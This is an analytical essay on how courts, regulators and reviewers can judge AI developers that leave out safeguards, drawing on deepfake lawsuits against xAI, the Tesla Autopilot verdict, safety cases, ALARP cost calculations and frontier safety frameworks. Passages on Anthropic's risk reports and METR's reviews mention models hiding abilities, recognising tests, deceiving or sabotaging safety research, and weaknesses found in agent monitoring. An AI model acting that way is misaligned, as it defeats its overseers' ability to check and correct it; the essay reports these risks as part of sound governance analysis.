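Private plaintiffs rely more heavily on the marketing. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over images that a man had made from their school photographs. Yona, in *Tennessee Teens Bring Class-Action Suit Against Elon Musk and xAI*, reports that the plaintiffs cite an announcement promising "edgier, more visually daring narratives". They argue that such statements, together with the missing safeguards, show that xAI intended people to use Grok for sexual content, with no regard for those who had not consented. That argument combines purpose towards a use that can be lawful with recklessness towards the abuse.

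The man reached Grok through another company's product. If he never saw xAI's promotion, it couldn't have prompted him to do anything, but it could still be evidence of what xAI intended, as StreamCast's draft advertisements were in *Grokster*.

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued over sexualised images of herself. Stone's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) lists mostly ordinary product claims in her suit, such as defective design and failure to warn. Her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress goes further, although recklessness is enough for that claim in most states.

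Much of the litigation so far has been about where these cases should be heard, which does not settle what the word "spicy" proves. A California judge refused to pause the class action or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. xAI has also sued St. Clair for bringing her case outside Texas.

### "Autopilot" and *Benavides v. Tesla*

However, a jury has reached a verdict on another product with a suggestive name and a missing limit. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed but needs an attentive driver. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

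Tesla had designed the steering feature for motorways and told drivers in the manual to keep watching the road. Tesla did not stop them from using Autopilot elsewhere, although the NTSB had recommended in 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. McGee told the jury he had trusted the technology too much. Tesla replied that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

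In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

Nobody claimed that Tesla wanted its cars to crash. The name "Autopilot" appealed to ordinary drivers, careful and careless alike, so it isn't evidence that Tesla was seeking out wrongdoers. But a driver who hears the name may expect the car to drive itself, which makes it more foreseeable that he will look away and weakens Tesla's reliance on the warnings in the manual. The jurors answered questions about the car's design and warnings, so we can't tell how much weight they gave the name.

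In December 2025, California's motor vehicle regulator adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and Tesla stopped using the word in its marketing there to avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales licence. The finding was about what buyers would believe. Courts may similarly treat the name "Spicy" as evidence that xAI could foresee what users would do, without treating it as proof that xAI wanted them to do it.

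### "Uncensored" and "fewer refusals"

Many developers advertise in vaguer terms. According to Fortune (2025), when Musk promised that Grok would give unfiltered answers, he was also accusing OpenAI of building "woke AI". He was evidently addressing people who found other chatbots politically timid, so it would be unreasonable to treat that promise as an offer of fake nudes.

"Fewer refusals" can describe an improvement. If a rival's rate of wrong refusals were 1%, compared with the image company's 3%, the rival could fairly advertise the difference.

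| Wording | Why a lawful customer might respond | What would make it stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer refusals" | The customer is tired of wrongly blocked requests. | The sample requests are ones that most rivals rightly refuse. |
| "Uncensored" | The customer writes violent fiction or wants lawful adult content. | The company advertises on a forum for fake nudes. |
| "We keep no records" | The customer works with confidential material. | The advertisement adds that "she'll never find out". |

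Suppose the image company calls its generator "uncensored". A company that wanted the abuse might have a 30% chance of choosing that word, one that accepted the risk 25%, and one that did not appreciate the risk 15%. If we start from the probabilities we reached after considering the missing filter, the word raises the chance that the company wanted the abuse only from 8% to 11%.

Now suppose the company put the same word in an advertisement on a forum for fake nudes. The chance of that might still be 30% for a company that wanted the abuse, but only 3% for one that accepted the risk and 1% for one that did not appreciate it. The probability that the company wanted the abuse would be about 52%. These figures are invented too, and they assume that the company itself chose the forum.

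## What a safety case must say about measures not taken

Advertising shows how a company sold its product, but seldom why it left a safeguard out. In some industries, a company must give its reasons for leaving a safeguard out before it starts operating. It does so in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

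A safety case starts with a claim. The image company might claim that the public can use its generator without making more than a handful of sexual images of real people. Its evidence would include the engineers' test results. The company would then have to argue that those results support the claim. It might argue that the test prompts resemble what users will type, that it is selling the same version it tested, and that a 4% failure rate is low enough. Each of these points needs its own evidence, so a full safety case can run to hundreds of pages.

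Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a "defeater". A defeater can show that the company's claim is false, as when a journalist makes fifty fake nudes in an afternoon, or only that the company's tests prove less than it thought, as when a reviewer notices that all the test prompts were in English. People who write good safety cases look for defeaters themselves, then either answer them or admit that they can't.

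With the filter off, the failure rate in the company's own tests is 40%, which disproves its claim. It could instead claim that it has reduced the risk as far as it reasonably can, but then it would have to list the measures it did not take and explain why, because overlooking a single reasonable measure would make the claim false. A company that claims only that its risk is below some limit can make its case without mentioning the safeguards it left out.

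### Justifying an omission before the harm

Britain developed safety cases after a series of industrial disasters. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, the government began licensing civil nuclear sites, and operators had to satisfy inspectors that a plant was safe before running it. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and this became compulsory in 1992.

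In a trial, the accuser has to prove what the company did wrong, so the company may benefit if nobody can find out why the filter was off. A company presenting a safety case has to persuade a sceptical reviewer, so the lack of an explanation counts against it.

A safety case also has to justify the measures left out before anyone gets hurt. The image company would have to defend leaving the filter off before anyone had appeared in a fake nude, so its managers could not invent a reason later. The reviewer also could not be swayed by knowing the outcome, as the students who judged the Duluth drawbridge case were.

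Safety cases are biased towards approval, because the people who write them usually work for a company that wants to go ahead. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that officials and companies had practised "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, so serious problems persisted while procedures looked correct on paper.

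### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a rule for deciding which measures a company may leave out. The usual definition comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The Coal Board argued that it couldn't afford to prop up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because only the stretches likely to collapse needed props. An AI developer makes much the same argument as the Coal Board when it says it can't filter everything.

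The court described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the "sacrifice" needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner may leave a measure out only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", according to the judgment quoted in *ALARP "at a glance"* by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner must do this weighing "at a point of time anterior to the accident", according to another line of the judgment quoted by Bampton (2025).

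Under this rule, HSE presumes that a company should adopt a measure unless the company shows why not. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. A measure can therefore cost more than the harm it prevents and still be required, which makes the rule stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence.

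UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views circulated among pipeline operators, puts the test as a formula. A company may leave a measure out if:

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

HSE says that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factor and that inspectors must judge each case separately. But its nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. At a factor of 10, a company would have to spend up to £10 million to prevent £1 million of harm.

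Most cases don't need a calculation, because inspectors first compare what the company does with recognised good practice. A company can't use a calculation to justify falling below that standard. If a technology is too new to have its own standard, HSE expects the company to follow whatever good practice does apply and then consider what more it could do. But a precaution doesn't become compulsory just because a few careful firms have adopted it. If one rival had a filter that let only 1% of abusive requests through, the image company would not automatically have to match it.

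### The image company's calculation

ALARP is a rule about health and safety at work, so a reviewer who applied it to an image generator would be using it outside its field. Suppose the generator receives 1,000,000 requests a month, 1,000 of which seek sexual images of real people. Suppose also that each such image does £5,000 of harm, each wrong refusal causes a lawful user £0.50 worth of annoyance, and the filter costs £50,000 a month to run.

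| Monthly effect of the filter | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images prevented | 1,000 × (40% − 4%) | 360 |
| Value of the harm prevented | 360 × £5,000 | £1,800,000 |
| Lawful requests wrongly blocked | 999,000 × 3% | 29,970 |
| Cost of those refusals | 29,970 × £0.50 | about £15,000 |
| Cost of running the filter | | £50,000 |
| Total cost | £15,000 + £50,000 | about £65,000 |

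The filter costs less than 4% of the harm it prevents, so leaving it off fails the test by a wide margin. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company could justify the omission only if it valued each image at less than about £60 (£65,000 ÷ 360 ÷ 3). With a factor of 10, the limit would be about £18.

HSE expects companies to vary their assumptions and check whether the answer changes, particularly when they are arguing against a precaution. The £5,000 is the easiest figure to attack, because being in a fake nude has no market price, but the company could divide it by 80 and still fail to justify the omission with a factor of 3. The number of abusive requests deserves more attention. If the company sells mainly to architects and only ten requests in a million are for such images, the filter prevents 3.6 images a month, worth £18,000. The filter then costs 3.6 times its benefit, so the company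 can justify omitting it with a factor of 3 but not with a factor of 10.

The table leaves out the three-week delay because it happens only once. If the delay costs £720,000 and the company expects to sell the generator for two years, the delay adds £30,000 a month. That raises the limit from £60 to about £88 an image, which hardly helps.

The company has a better argument for launching on time and turning the filter on in the fourth week. Without the filter, users would make about 280 sexual images of real people in the first three weeks. Delaying the launch would prevent all of them and cost £720,000. With a factor of 3, launching on time passes if each image does less than about £860 of harm. It still fails at £5,000 an image, but a reviewer who thought that figure far too high might accept three weeks without the filter and still reject two years.

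### What the figures hide

In all these sums, a pound of harm counts the same whoever suffers it. But the company saves the £50,000 and its customers avoid mistaken refusals, while the harm falls on people who may never have heard of the product. They didn't agree to this trade-off and gain nothing from it, which is a good reason to use a high disproportion factor. *Edwards* concerned an employer's duty to a man it paid, and the woman in the picture has even less say than he did.

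Averages can also hide large differences between the people affected. The £5,000 average might cover both a celebrity whose lawyers get the picture removed in an hour and a schoolgirl who stops going to school. A wrong refusal might not matter to someone making a birthday card, but a medical illustrator who gets one every day may have to find another tool. A careful safety case would give separate figures for these groups.

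It is also unclear which costs the company may count as its sacrifice. In *Edwards* the mine owner would have paid for the props, whereas here lawful users bear nearly a quarter of the filter's cost. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous sites, requires a company to subtract its own savings from the cost of a measure. If the filter saved the image company £20,000 a month in handling complaints, the net cost would fall to £45,000. The company could not argue that it is unable to afford the filter, since HSE does not consider a company's size or finances, according to the UK Ministry of Defence (2019).

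The company could fairly object that some blocked users would go to a rival and make the same picture there. If half of them did, the filter would prevent only 180 images, and the limit would double to about £120. But if every company made this argument, none would need a filter.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

Two papers from 2024 set out how AI developers could adopt the practice. In one of them, *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing one, that the controls around it are strong enough, that it can be trusted even though it is capable, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. A developer that can prove its system is incapable of causing a catastrophe has a good reason to leave safeguards out. The image company cannot make that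 argument, because its own test results contradict it.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* that both companies and regulators could use safety cases, but that more work was needed before anyone could base important decisions on them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that pays testers to measure how much effort misusing the system takes, then estimates how many people would give up. A reviewer would learn more about the image company's filter from this kind of estimate than from the 4% figure, because it allows for users who keep trying.

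Anthropic began publishing something similar in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that Anthropic's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Early in 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally, which METR published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

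Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, looks much more like a traditional safety case. Its section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developer did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims, some divided into smaller ones. Anthropic also lists doubts that could defeat its argument, such as the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes or recognize tests more often than it thinks.

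All eight claims concern how large the risk is or how well Anthropic has understood it, not whether Anthropic has taken every reasonable measure. Even if the argument succeeded completely, a reader would still not know whether Anthropic had turned down a safeguard that required little money or effort.

The claims are also hard to prove wrong. Anthropic writes, for instance, that catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and it is hard to imagine what a reviewer could find to contradict this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider can cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

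### What an outside reader can check

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

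Using the argument alone, Jurkovic and colleagues could ask in their review whether the evidence supported each claim and which claims the conclusion depended on. That matters for judging omissions, because if limited capabilities keep the risk low, a missing safeguard may do little harm today but a great deal once the models improve.

A member of the public could not have made all the same checks. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues came to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not check what Anthropic had left out of the internal version. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the report, thezvi observes that readers have to presume that Anthropic has not left out the worst without saying so.

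Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. Still, if a company can veto reviews of its work, the public may see only those the company is willing to have published.

METR has since had better access. In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team and kept no veto over their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The staff saw extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

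METR's better access did not give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know roughly what was redacted and Anthropic's reason for redacting it, but they have to trust METR about what the evidence showed.

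Some faults don't show up in any document. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. If Anthropic didn't know about them, no reviewer could have found them by reading its report.

### What an unexplained gap supports

Suppose the image company submits a safety case that never mentions the filter, and a reviewer hears about the filter from an engineer. She can conclude that the company has not justified launching without it, even if she doesn't know whether the author had never heard of the filter, thought it was unfinished, or hid it.

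In May 2026, METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). This finding was about Anthropic's reasoning and didn't mean that the risk was high, let alone that anyone at Anthropic wanted a catastrophe.

Omitting the filter from a safety case is weak evidence of motive because companies with very different motives leave similar gaps. Suppose a company that wanted the abuse would have an 80% chance of omitting it, one that accepted the risk 60%, and one that did not appreciate the risk 50%. If the reviewer starts from the probabilities we reached after considering the missing filter, the omission raises the chance that the company wanted the abuse only from 8% to 11%.

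A gap in safeguards may not reflect a decision. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a gap in one of its classifiers, which screen for dangerous content, had lasted eleven months before it noticed. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If that account is right, nobody chose to leave the gap open. The delay justifies serious criticism of how Anthropic checked its safeguards, but it is poor evidence of intent.

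Even deliberate concealment usually does not prove a wish to cause harm. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that BAE Systems' safety case had left about 40% of the aircraft's hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and that the company had deliberately not told its customer how many there were. He blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism. Nobody suggested that those involved wanted the Nimrod to crash, and many of them had assumed it was safe anyway because it had been flying for over thirty years.

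The reviewer would learn more about motive from what the image company did write down. Suppose an early draft of its calculation lists the filter's costs, including £400,000 a month in lost subscriptions from people who want sexual images of real people. The managers would then have known they were earning money from the abuse, and would have counted that money as a reason to leave the filter off.

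## Public safety commitments as a standard for judging omissions

Outsiders rarely see a company's draft calculations, but anyone can compare its published promises with what it shipped. Suppose the image company wrote on its website four months before the launch, "Our generator will block sexual images of real people," and then shipped the generator with the filter off.

The managers can hardly say that the risk never occurred to anyone, because the company named it in its promise. They would also struggle to say that they thought a filter was impossible, unless their engineers ran into trouble after the company made the promise. A school may also have chosen the generator because of that promise. The woman in a fake nude had probably never heard of the company, so this point helps the school's complaint more than hers. A vague promise is much weaker evidence, because a company can say it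 "takes safety seriously" without ever having heard of the risk or the filter.

A broken safety promise supports a charge of deception more directly than a charge that the company wanted the harm. A company that wanted a model that produced harmful images might promise a filter to hide that, but a company that meant to install one and ran out of time would break the same promise. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them, without proving that the company meant to mislead anyone.

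Because the company said its generator "will block" sexual images, breaking the promise doesn't show that the company lied when it made it, whereas "blocks" would have been false on launch day. To win a fraud case, the school would generally have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise. Lord Justice Bowen, an English judge, explained in 1885 that such a promise can be a lie because a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". Here the question is whether the company meant to install the filter, and a project plan that never set aside the three weeks would suggest it did not.

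American authorities are already looking at AI developers in this way. In October 2026, the FTC demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic provide documents about safeguards and safety incidents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of OpenAI. A coalition of state attorneys general says OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and other laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither step is a finding that OpenAI deceived anyone.

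### Which promises bind

The most detailed promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. More companies joined later. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

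OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that links safeguards to dangerous levels of ability, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Each company tests whether its models have reached those levels.

In California, such promises can have legal force. The state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and comply with it. The law has applied since January 2026 to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, and good faith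 excuses such a statement only if it was also reasonable in the circumstances.

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sexual images of real people fall outside it, however many there are. The attack on Hugging Face also fell outside it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One reason may be that developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury.

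A developer may also have more than one framework. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and says it addresses legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in addition to its *Preparedness Framework*, to cover the risks regulated by SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. A company that breaks a promise in its more ambitious framework may have misled people without breaking the promises that SB 53 enforces.

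The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires every provider of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company can show compliance by signing the code, and one that refuses must show it another way. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

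### Comparing the promise with the omission

An investigator has to start with the edition of the developer's safety policy that was in force on the day of the release. Anthropic has issued nine editions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released its first model under that standard. Anyone who judged the release by the March edition could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it had already withdrawn. The timing could mean that Anthropic knew it would miss the old standard, or just that it reread its rules because a launch was approaching. Anthropic said that the insiders who might be able to steal a model added little to the risks the standard addressed.

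The next step is to separate firm promises from aims. Anthropic makes a firm promise when it writes that it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but it describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". Missing such a goal doesn't make a company dishonest, although if nobody worked on the goal, that may reflect the company's priorities.

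Even a firm promise may have conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leaders approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, so releasing a model against that advice is not necessarily a breach. It would still be excellent evidence that the leaders knew about the risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before a model is released outside the company, but not before Google uses it internally.

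A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, was about when OpenAI's safety commitments required certain safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. According to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. It admitted that the commitment's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

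OpenAI also had no definitive test of whether a model could work independently for long periods, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. Nolan reports no official finding, so this remains an alleged breach. Messages from before the release would help show whether OpenAI was honest. If its staff had always read the condition as the company later explained it, OpenAI's worst fault would be poor drafting. If they had planned to add the safeguards until the schedule slipped, the explanation would look like an excuse.

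An investigator should also check whether the developer announced a change. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and justify the change, so the public may rely for a month on a promise that the company has already replaced. Anthropic goes further by promising to publish each new edition on or before the day it takes effect. A company can also publish a change without drawing much attention to it. According to frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Google's April 2026 edition was its fourth and the only one without a press release.

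Finally, the promise has to cover the missing safeguard. If the image company had promised only to block "explicit" images, it could leave bikini pictures unfiltered without breaking that promise. The frontier frameworks address large-scale harm, so they are little help in judging cases that involve a fake nude or one person's suicide. For those, an investigator needs other documents, such as terms of service or the behaviour rules that OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT.

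### When a rival has weaker safeguards

A developer may say that it left out a safeguard because a competitor had already released a similar model without one. All three companies have allowed for this situation in different ways. OpenAI's clause is in the announcement of its April 2025 framework.

| Developer | What it may do if a rival's safeguards are weak | Does the clause require an announcement? |
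|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Relax its own requirements, if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and its safeguards remain more protective. | Yes, and OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed. |
| Google (2026) | Count the rival's weak safeguards as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk. | No |
| Anthropic (2026) | Go ahead without the strong safety argument it would otherwise require for its most capable models, while keeping its basic protections. | No |

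Anthropic's clause works the opposite way from the others. The company promises to delay its most capable models until they meet a higher standard, but only if it is clearly ahead or all its close competitors have strong safeguards. If even one close competitor lacks them, neither condition holds. Anthropic says it might pause anyway, and admits it will often lack the information to know whether a condition applies.

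OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check. If OpenAI dropped a safeguard and later blamed a rival, an investigator could look for the public acknowledgement. But keeping safeguards "more protective" than a rival's may not require much. If the rival's image generator complied with 40% of abusive requests, an OpenAI generator that complied with 39% would be more protective. The limit on overall risk is the more important condition, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that limit.

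Google's reasoning makes sense for a single release, since a criminal gains little from a second model with the same capabilities. But it has the same flaw as the image company's argument that blocked users would just go elsewhere, because two companies with weak safeguards can each use the other as an excuse. In any case, a developer that relies on such a clause has shown that it knew about the risk and accepted it, which is not evidence that it wanted the harm.

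### Do developers keep their promises?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on earlier promises, made in 2023 and 2024. They split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst with 13%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 scored zero.

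Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, so a zero doesn't mean that the company broke it. A company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The scores are better evidence of how little outsiders can check than of broken promises.

Vague safety commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the quality of 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that outside assessments of compliance are still limited and that no standardised external audits exist.

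Developers sometimes publicly rate their own models as dangerous. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its *Preparedness Framework*. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards. If OpenAI left those safeguards out, it could hardly deny that it knew about the risk or that its own framework called for them. But the rating doesn't show whether the safeguards work.

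Anthropic has made the best-documented departure from an earlier promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that commitment. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it said this situation had not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the change as abandoning many previous commitments.

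Anthropic published the change and its reasons, so a customer who read the policy in March 2026 was not deceived about it. Someone who went to work there in 2024 because of the old promise has a stronger complaint. The revision is evidence of how far to trust the company's promises, but it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic has left out any safeguard, so it is weak evidence about any particular release.

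### Industry custom

If a developer has made no useful public safety commitments, an investigator can compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, American courts generally treat a failure to follow safety customs as strong evidence of negligence. Following those customs is much weaker evidence in a defendant's favour, as a case about tugboats shows.

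In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges under tow to New York. Neither of the two tugs had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather warnings that would have sent them to shelter. Hardly any tug company supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that a good radio cost little.

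Hand's reasoning matters for AI because so few companies set the industry's custom. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that copied the best practices of every rival would still score only 54%, which leaves gaps that no company had filled. A developer could also match the median framework and still fall far below what its competitors have shown to be possible.

Industry custom can also be evidence of intent. If every rival filters sexual images of real people, the image company's managers almost certainly knew about such filters, and they need a reason for omitting one. If no rival does, the managers may never have considered adding a filter. A shared omission is therefore weaker evidence of intent, even if a court would find the whole industry negligent. But it doesn't weaken the evidence against managers who had a working filter and had seen the test results.

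### Rewarding companies that promise nothing

There is a serious objection to judging developers by their published commitments. A company that makes no promises can't break any, so critics will find most to complain about in the companies that published the most detail, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to keep quiet. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about what a company can do is better than promises it won't keep, but also raises the possibility that rivals will weaken their own commitments.

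A law can make safety commitments compulsory, as SB 53 does for large developers, but the commitments can still be vague, and a developer that promises less has less to comply with. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, describes SB 53's minimum as little more than having to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

It is better to judge an omission before considering any promise the company made. If two image companies both ship with a working filter switched off, and only one had promised to turn it on, both should answer for the resulting images under the same rule, such as reasonable care or the EU's ban. The company that made the promise should also answer for misleading its customers. If a regulator punished only the broken promise, the next company would delete its promise and leave the filter off.

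This works for fake nudes because the same rules apply to both companies. It works less well for catastrophic risks in California, where SB 53 mostly enforces what each developer chose to write. A regulator there could at least ask a developer why its framework lacks a safeguard that most competitors have promised, but this would miss any safeguard that every developer had left out.

A company that makes no promise can also lose sales. A school can refuse to buy the image generator unless the company promises in the contract to block these images. But the school's contract would not cover images that other customers make.

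## Records that would make the judgment fair

Even if a school gets a promise about the filter in its contract, it won't learn from a broken promise why the filter was off. The managers knew the reason on launch day. If they had written it down then, nobody would have to work it out later from advertisements, old web pages and the memories of former employees.

A record helps an outsider only if companies with different motives would probably write different things in it. "We considered safety carefully" is useless, because a company that wanted the sexual images and one that dreaded them could both write it. The record should also contain only what the company knew at the time, so that later readers can judge the decision without being swayed by the harm that followed.

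### A decision record, filled in

A decision record is a dated note that a company writes when it adopts or rejects a safeguard. It lists the options, the evidence, the reasons and the people responsible. Nobody knows what the image company's managers were thinking, so this is only one record they might have written.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 3 March, eleven days before launch |
| Risk | Users will make sexual images of real people without their consent. We expect 500 to 5,000 such requests in the first three weeks. |
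| Options | A: launch three weeks late with the filter on. B: launch on time and turn the filter on three weeks later. C: launch on time, but refuse every request about a real person until the filter is on. |
| Test results | The system complies with 40% of test prompts without the filter and 4% with it. The filter wrongly blocks 3% of lawful requests. All the prompts were in English. |
| Cost | About $900,000 in lost sales for A and $150,000 for C |
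| Other safeguards relied on | Staff will close abusers' accounts after a complaint. We have not tested how quickly they can do this. |
| Decision and reasons | B. We have promised customers this launch date, and many of them want to edit pictures of their own staff. |
| Dissent | The head of safety preferred C and thinks account closures will come too late for the first victims. |
| Who decided | The chief executive, after reading the test report |
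| What would reopen the decision | Ten complaints, or one about a child. Otherwise the filter goes on by 4 April. |

This record would hurt the company. At a 40% success rate, the chief executive expected between 200 and 2,000 sexual images of real people, and turned down a $150,000 option that would have prevented nearly all of them. A jury could well call that conscious disregard. Because the record shows who decided, the court would also not have to hear arguments about whether to combine what different employees knew.

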